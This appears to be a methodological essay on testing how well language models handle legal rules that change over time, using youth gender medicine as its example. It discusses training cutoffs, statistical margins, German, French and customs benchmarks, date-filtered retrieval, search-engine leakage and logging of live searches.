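| Questions | Model A, early cutoff | Model B, late cutoff | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control items | 72% | 80% | 8 points |
| Changed before both cutoffs | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Changed between the cutoffs | 30% | 66% | 36 points |
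| Changed after both cutoffs | 28% | 34% | 6 points |

The estimated benefit of the later cutoff is B's lead on changes between the cutoffs minus its lead on control items:

(66 − 30) − (80 − 72) = 28 points

The last row covers changes that neither model could have learned about. If B also led by 36 points there, its later cutoff would not explain the lead. B might be better at guessing which way courts rule, or its real cutoff might be later than the stated one. The calculation assumes that B's general advantage is the same size on every kind of question, which is less certain when the control items are easy.

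Reports should also break down scores by how long before the cutoff the rule changed, for example less than six months, six to 24 months, and more than 24 months. Recent changes have had less time to appear in news stories, summaries and court papers. When norregel compared values newer than the cutoff only with those from the previous 24 months, the gap in outdated answers fell from 17.8 to 8.5 points. Part of the original gap may therefore reflect how new a rule is rather than which side of the cutoff it falls on.

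The tester should apply the same penalty for wrong answers to both models and publish the results for each group of questions separately, because a single overall average would depend on how many questions the test happens to have in each group.

### Why 300 questions can count as 55

Suppose the test has 300 questions, ten on each of 30 change events. A model that has learned nothing about the Kansas court order will probably get most of the ten Kansas questions wrong, so the tenth question adds much less information than the first.

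Let *m* be the number of questions per event, σ² the variance of the score on one question, and ρ the correlation between two questions on the same event. The total score on one event has variance

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the average score on that event:

(σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is called the design effect. It would be 1 if the questions were independent. With ten questions per event and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 questions therefore carry as much information as 300 / 5.5, or about 55, independent ones. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is

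1.96 × √(0.25 / 55) ≈ 13 points

A tester who treated all 300 questions as independent would report about 6 points. Writing more questions on the same events hardly helps, as the table shows.

| Events | Questions per event | Total questions | Equivalent independent questions | Margin of error near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 | 13 points |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 57 | 13 points |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 100 | 10 points |
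| 100 | 3 | 300 | 150 | 8 points |

With a correlation of 0.5, 30 events can never be worth more than 60 independent questions, however many questions the tester writes about each.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. If it were 0.2, the original 300 questions would be equivalent to about 107 independent ones, with a margin of 9 or 10 points. norregel's results suggest that correlation between questions is a real problem. Nicolaysen calculated the intervals by resampling whole series instead of single questions, and Opus 5.5's score of 46.7% has an interval from 35.4% to 56.2%, a margin of about 10 points. With 880 independent questions, the margin would have been about 3 points. The 880 questions were therefore equivalent to roughly 90 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 96 series they came from.

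*ViAdminShift* resamples whole provinces for the same reason, with a design effect of about 2. With sets of 80 wards, it can detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more. A model that got none of the 80 right could still have a true success rate of up to 14%.

Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the margin of error, because many questions are easy or hard for both. Suppose that on 14% of the 300 questions only B is right, and on 6% only A is right, so B leads by 8 points. Assuming the same design effect, the margin of error on that lead is about 12 points, so the lead could still be due to chance. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the margin would be about 19 points.

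The questions about changes between two cutoffs are a bigger problem. If only six of the 30 events fall between the cutoffs, their 60 questions carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the margin of error on one model's score is about 30 points. A few months between cutoffs could easily leave fewer than six events, and testing more models doesn't add any. The remedy is to cover more places where the rules changed, with two or three questions on each, and to choose models whose cutoffs are at least a year apart.

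## A German test of web search and date-filtered documents

norregel was a closed-book test, but many chatbots now search the web before they answer a legal question. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair tested how well this works for new and superseded German statutes, and compared web search with a collection of laws filtered by date.

### Missing a new rule, or applying it too early

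The test has 312 questions in three groups. The 115 questions in the first group depend on changes to the law made after 1 November 2024, which is later than the training cutoffs of the two models that answered them. In one, a tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email ten days later. The landlord says the objection needs a handwritten signature. The law used to require one, but an email has been enough since 1 January 2025, so the tenant is right. A model without information about the change will answer that the landlord is right.

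The 197 questions in the other two groups test for recency bias, because an older version of the law governs them. In one, a police officer in March 2017 orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver, although a judge was available. The order was unlawful, because the exception for drunk-driving offences took effect only that August. A model that applies the current law will answer that it was lawful. Of these questions, 113 depend on one provision and 84 on several.

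The researchers used four settings:

- closed-book;
- web search;
- a dated collection searched by similarity, in which a program reads the date in the question, removes every version of the law not in force that day, and finds the six passages closest to the question in meaning; and
- the same dated collection searched by contents, in which the model picks provisions from the statute's table of contents.

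An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each reply with a reference answer and gave separate scores from 0 to 1 for its conclusion, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version it applied. The first table shows the share of replies that scored 1 for the conclusion.

| Questions | Model | Closed-book | Web search | Dated, by similarity | Dated, by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule governs | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
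| New rule governs | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| Old rule, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Old rule, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| Old rule, one provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% | 44.2% |
| Old rule, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 39.3% | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| Old rule, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2% | 64.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% |
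| Old rule, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4% | 29.8% | 39.3% | 45.2% |

The second table shows the share with full marks for applying the right version.

| Questions | Model | Closed-book | Web search | Dated, by similarity | Dated, by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule governs | ChatGPT-5.1 | 13.9% | 16.5% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| New rule governs | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5.2% | 55.7% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
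| Old rule, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.1% | 55.8% | 47.8% |
| Old rule, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0% | 62.8% | 73.5% | 68.1% |
| Old rule, one provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.4% | 15.0% | 47.8% | 46.9% |
| Old rule, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 17.9% | 31.0% | 40.5% | 50.0% |
| Old rule, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Old rule, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.5% | 10.7% | 29.8% | 32.1% |

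Both dated collections produced more accurate answers than closed-book answering in every row. Web search was much less consistent. It helped Claude Opus 4.5 a great deal, including on old rules, but ChatGPT-5.2 reached three fewer correct conclusions with it in each of its two groups. A difference of three questions could easily be due to chance, but search clearly did not help ChatGPT-5.2 reach the right conclusion about old law. Search also coincided with lower accuracy on telemedicine in the abortion audit.

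ChatGPT-5.1 gained little from search even on questions about new rules, where search should help most. The ChatGPT and Claude models could answer without searching, and ChatGPT-5.1 may often have done so. A record of its queries would show how often it searched.

The closed-book scores for conclusions also overstate how well the models did. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions about new rules, but none of its replies earned full marks for reasoning. Many of the questions have only two plausible answers, so a model can get the right one by luck, as with the Kansas questions.

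### How strong the evidence for recency bias is

The researchers checked for recency bias by splitting the old-rule questions at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of the questions' date range. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a 0-to-1 scale, on questions about more recent facts. There was no significant difference in the other settings.

The models' worse results on older cases are consistent with a web that has plenty of current law but few old versions. But the results don't show directly that models preferred the newest rule, because the grader did not record which wrong version a reply used. A model that found nothing about 2009 and guessed would also do worse on older cases. The researchers call their evidence for recency bias "mixed". A test set that stores every past and later answer can measure this bias directly by counting the wrong replies that match a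 later version of the rule.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the date filter, because the dated collections differ from web search in their sources and search method too. The researchers removed the filter for some of the questions and report a "substantial drop in accuracy", but they give no figures.

### The grader, the questions and the prompt

A legal expert marked 192 replies to 48 of the questions independently of the AI grader. Their overall agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, but it varied with what they were marking.

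| Replies compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All marks | 0.751 |
| Conclusion | 0.860 |
| Provisions cited | 0.549 |
| New-rule questions | 0.821 |
| Old-rule questions, one provision | 0.696 |
| Dated collections | 0.733 to 0.805 |
| Closed-book and web search | 0.593 to 0.639 |

The figures for the conclusions are therefore the safest to use. The grader was least reliable in the two settings that did worst, so the exact size of their deficit is uncertain, but grading errors alone could not explain a gap of 40 points.

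Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the questions and reference answers. Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 of them and kept 312. They rejected some because the change in the law did not affect the result, and others because the answer was legally wrong. Anyone building a gender-medicine test could use a model to draft questions, but should expect to discard more than half.

The prompt may have lowered the closed-book scores. It required models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to give a set refusal if the information was insufficient, but the closed-book setting provided no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions on a single old provision. Leaving those out raises its share of correct conclusions from 35% to 45%. ChatGPT-5.2 also refused 20 of the 84 questions on several provisions when it searched the dated collection by similarity. Some of those refusals may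 have been sensible, if the search had missed a provision the model needed.

Different models answered the new-rule and old-rule questions, so the test can't show which mistake any one model makes more often. A test on youth gender medicine should ask each model both kinds of question.

### French tax law, with and without the right version

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, treated finding the right law separately from reading it. Their benchmark, FiscalQA Pro, draws on 32,436 versions of articles in the French tax codes. For example, Article 219 set the standard rate of corporation tax at 33⅓% for 2018 and has set it at 25% since 2022. The two versions use nearly the same words, so a search that compares only meaning can hardly tell them apart.

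An earlier abstract of *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* reported results for 35 questions and four models. The August 2026 version has 209 questions and eleven models. An answer counts as exact only if it gives both the right article and the right figure.

| What the model had | Exact answers, 35 questions | Exact answers, 209 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | About 7% | 3.0% |
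| Current version of the law only | 11% | 2.7% |
| Search that selects versions by date | 83% | 98.3% |
| The right article in the right version | 87% | 99.1% |

The low scores are weak evidence of how often models get French tax law wrong, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had failed in four closed-book attempts. They also dropped questions whose answer still appeared in the current text, so a model that had only the current version was almost bound to fail. The two high scores show that current models can read an old tax rule correctly once they have it.

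Between the two versions, the researchers added questions, changed the search index and fixed a fault in how they shortened long articles, so the rise from 83% to 98% doesn't mean that models improved. The old limit of 6,000 characters had cut the answer out of some articles, and a tester could easily have mistaken the resulting failures for misreading by the models.

Search was also easier in this test than it would be for a parent asking about puberty blockers, because 84% of the questions included the article number. Nobody outside the project can rerun the search because the company behind it has not released it, but anyone can check the scores using the published replies.

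Cymbler and colleagues avoided AI graders because a grader may share the models' bias toward current law and accept a wrong answer that looks familiar. The German figures slightly support this worry, since the grader agreed less with the expert on old-rule questions than on new-rule ones, though it was given a reference answer. A program that matches numbers works well for tax rates and would work for effective and expiry dates in gender medicine, but it could not mark an explanation of what a Kansas injunction covered.

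### Customs rules and a false statement in the prompt

The customs benchmark by Sobhani and colleagues has 3,050 questions on 644 official documents from Bangladesh. Two customs experts judged 94.9% of the questions and answers correct at first, then repaired or replaced the rest. Nine models answered closed-book, with search, and with the source documents supplied. The search returned the clauses closest in meaning to the question, up to ten, and ignored dates.

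The questions fall into eight types. The table shows GPT-5.2's results on six of them and its average over all eight.

| Type of question | Closed-book | With search | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right document, code or date from four | 69.6% | 84.5% | 91.9% |
| Find a value in one document | 41.8% | 87.7% | 86.6% |
| Give the rule in force on a stated date | 46.4% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
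| Give the rule in force "three years later" | 11.1% | 32.4% | 59.7% |
| Put a series of changes in order | 25.7% | 31.4% | 66.2% |
| Correct a false statement about a rule | 1.8% | 21.5% | 26.7% |
| Average over all eight types | 35.4% | 57.1% | 68.5% |

Search was enough when one document contained the answer. It did much worse when the model had to put several changes in order, because missing one leaves a gap in the sequence. The same problem would arise in answering how many British orders had restricted private supply by January 2025.

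GPT-5.2 had the highest average score both closed-book and when given the documents, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a point higher with search. The benchmark's abstract gives 59.7% as the highest score for working out a date from a phrase like "three years later", but its results table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 68.0%.

In the last type of question, the prompt contains a confident but false account of a rule. Even when the correct clauses appeared above it, no model scored more than 25.1%. This is worrying, because parents may well paste an old news story into a chatbot and ask whether it is right. The problem is probably smaller than the scores suggest, because some reference answers contain several dates, and a reply that rejected the false statement but omitted one date could not get full marks. There were also only 116 questions of this type.

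### Five settings for youth gender medicine

None of the three benchmarks can separate every possible fault. The German test never supplied the correct passage, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's 50% reflects poor search or poor reading. The French test had no live search, and the customs benchmark had no date filter. A test on youth gender medicine should use five settings:

- **closed-book**, in which the model gets only the question;
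- **live search**, in which it searches the web on the run date;
- **frozen collection**, in which it searches a saved set of dated documents, old and new, that stays the same from run to run;
- **filtered collection**, in which it searches the same set after the tester removes everything that did not apply on the as-of date; and
- **correct passage**, in which the tester supplies the text that the answer key is based on.

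Let *C*, *F*, *D* and *P* be a model's accuracy in the closed-book, frozen, filtered and correct-passage settings. The total benefit of having the right text then splits into three parts:

*P* − *C* = (*P* − *D*) + (*D* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*)

*P* − *D* is how far the score drops when the model has to find the passage itself, and *D* − *F* is how much further it drops when documents from other dates are mixed in. *F* − *C* is how much undated search adds to memory. Any gap between *P* and 100% comes from misreading, unless the question or answer key is wrong. The invented scores below show why a tester needs all of these.

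| Setting | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Live search | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Frozen collection | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Filtered collection | 90% | 64% | 63% |
| Correct passage | 94% | 95% | 66% |

The three systems perform about the same on live search alone. System X has trouble with dates, and its score rises 30 points when the documents are filtered by date. System Y answers well when given the right document but can't find it, even when searching only documents that applied on the date in question. System Z gets a third of the questions wrong even when given the answer, so better search would hardly help it.

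The gap between live search and the frozen collection is harder to interpret, because both the documents and the search engine differ. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave models 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Changing only the search method raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 14.6% to 35.4%. A tester who compared two chatbots with different search engines could mistake a difference of that size for a difference between the models.

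A date filter also shrinks the collection, which helps search whether or not dates were the problem. To check for this, the tester can remove the same number of irrelevant documents at random and see how much accuracy improves.

### What a date filter has to know

Date filtering can mean keeping pages published before a given day or keeping rules in force on that day. The German and French tests used the second kind, which a legal test needs for statutes and orders. An article from early May 2024 saying that British private clinics could start new patients on puberty blockers would pass a filter for pages published before 15 July 2024, although it was out of date by then. An article published later would fail, even if it gave an accurate history of the orders.

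Court orders are harder to handle than amendments. When Parliament or the Bundestag amends a statute, the old version gets an end date, but when a judge blocks a ban, the statute usually stays as it was. For a question about Kansas on 1 June 2026, a date filter would correctly keep Senate Bill 63. If the search then missed the injunction, the model would have a correctly dated law and still give the wrong answer. The correct passage for that question therefore consists of both the bill and the injunction, and the collection should link each statute to the orders that affect it and return them together.

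The filter also needs the right date. The German system took it from the question, but a question can contain more than one. Suppose a patient in Belfast began treatment on 1 July 2024 and the question is about supply on 1 September. A program that picks the first date will retrieve the law from before the ban applied in Northern Ireland. The test set stores the as-of date, so the tester can pass it to the filter. In a separate run, the model can extract the date itself, which is closer to what a real product has to do.

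### One question as of 15 July 2024

Suppose a tester asks on 10 December 2026 whether a pharmacy in England could lawfully supply a new private patient with puberty blockers for gender dysphoria on 15 July 2024. Live search returns pages about the indefinite ban, which began in January 2025. The model's answer is no, which is correct only because the emergency order in force that July had the same effect as the later ban.

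A better question is "On 15 July 2024, did the order restricting private supply of puberty blockers in England have an expiry date, and if so, what was it?" The correct answer is 2 September 2024. A model that relies on the pages about the indefinite ban will answer that there was no expiry date. The table shows what this wrong answer would suggest in each setting.

| Setting | What the model has | Likely fault if it says "no expiry date" |
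|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question | It never learned the July order, or it applies the later one |
| Live search | Pages on the indefinite ban | Search returned the wrong period, and the model didn't notice |
| Frozen collection | Search over all four orders and news about them | It found or chose the wrong order |
| Filtered collection | Search over documents that applied on 15 July | Search missed the order, or the model relied on memory |
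| Correct passage | The order's text on when it starts and ends | It misread the text or ignored it |

If the model is wrong in the first three settings and right in the last two, it can find and read the July order once the later orders are removed. It is mishandling dates, and a date filter would probably fix that. If it is right closed-book and wrong with live search, the search has made its answer worse. One question can't establish either pattern because replies vary from run to run, so the tester should repeat the question and look for the same pattern in other places.

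A similar yes-or-no question about Belfast, which the ban had not yet reached, would expose the mistake, because pages about the indefinite ban describe it as covering the whole United Kingdom.

### Date limits on ordinary search engines

A tester could try to avoid building a collection by limiting Google results to pages from before 15 July 2024. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how well such limits work. For about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes, they restricted searches to the period before each question opened and examined roughly 100 pages per question.

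| Result | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue to the outcome | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page stating the outcome | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A chatbot that opens five pages will find fewer of these than a study that opens 100. Also, an AI model sorted the pages, and its scores matched those of human reviewers on 76% of a sample. Even so, a third of pages is far too many for a test that depends on the filter.

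The later information got in through four routes. Some publishers had updated an old page. Others showed links to new stories beside an old article. Some pages displayed the wrong date, like the British news item whose web address is dated twelve days before the court ruling it reports. Finally, readers can learn from what a page leaves out. For example, if a detailed timeline that runs to 2025 mentions no war, they can infer that there wasn't one.

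The order of search results can also reveal later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. It returned prominent articles on conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas war only in 2023.

In forecasting, later information makes a model look better than it is. When El Lahib and colleagues gave a model the pages with strong clues, its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, fell from 0.24 to 0.11. In a legal test, later information can raise or lower the model's score. The model may mistake the current rule on a later page for the rule at the earlier date being tested, or it may find the right answer in that page's account of the rule's history.

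### What to log, and why a live score can't be repeated

The tester needs a record of each live search to tell these cases apart. The table gives an invented entry for the expiry-date question.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run date and time | 10 December 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Model and settings | Exact version, search on, reasoning setting, full prompt |
| Queries | "puberty blockers ban expiry England" |
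| Pages returned, in order | Three news stories, then a government announcement |
| Pages opened | The first news story and the announcement |
| Pages that failed to load | The text of the July order |
| Page dates | Date shown by the search engine, date printed on the page, latest event in the text |
| Saved copy | The text of each page as the model received it |
| Reply | Full text, with any citations |

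Three page dates are necessary because any one of them can be wrong. The failed page matters too because in this example the model tried to read the right document and could not. *ScholarGym* (2026) cites earlier work in which blocked pages and timeouts, rather than the model, often caused failures in live-search tests. The log should also show whether a search found the test set itself, because a model can look up the answer keys once they are public.

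Not every product allows this much logging. According to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Tongyi Deep Research shows its queries, the pages it retrieved and its reasoning. Gemini Deep Research shows only the addresses it visited and summaries of what it found. The tester can save those pages separately within minutes of the run, but these copies may differ from what the model saw.

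Even a complete log doesn't make a live-search score repeatable. Suppose a model gets 58% in December 2026 and 66% in March 2027. Its developer may have improved it, the search engine may have changed its ranking, or someone may in the meantime have published a clear history of the British orders. Nobody can rerun the test on the web as it was in December to find out which.

Anyone can still regrade the saved replies with a different penalty, or give the saved pages to another model to see whether it reads them better. But they can't learn what that model would have searched for, or what the search engine would have returned in December. A frozen collection solves this by letting every model search the same documents at any time. *DRBench Pro* (2026) uses a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 July 2026. A single copy like that has only one version of each article, whereas a gender-medicine collection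 would also need the superseded orders and earlier guidelines.

Live search is still worth testing because it is what parents use when they ask a chatbot. The tester should run each model several times, all on the same day, and print the date beside every score.
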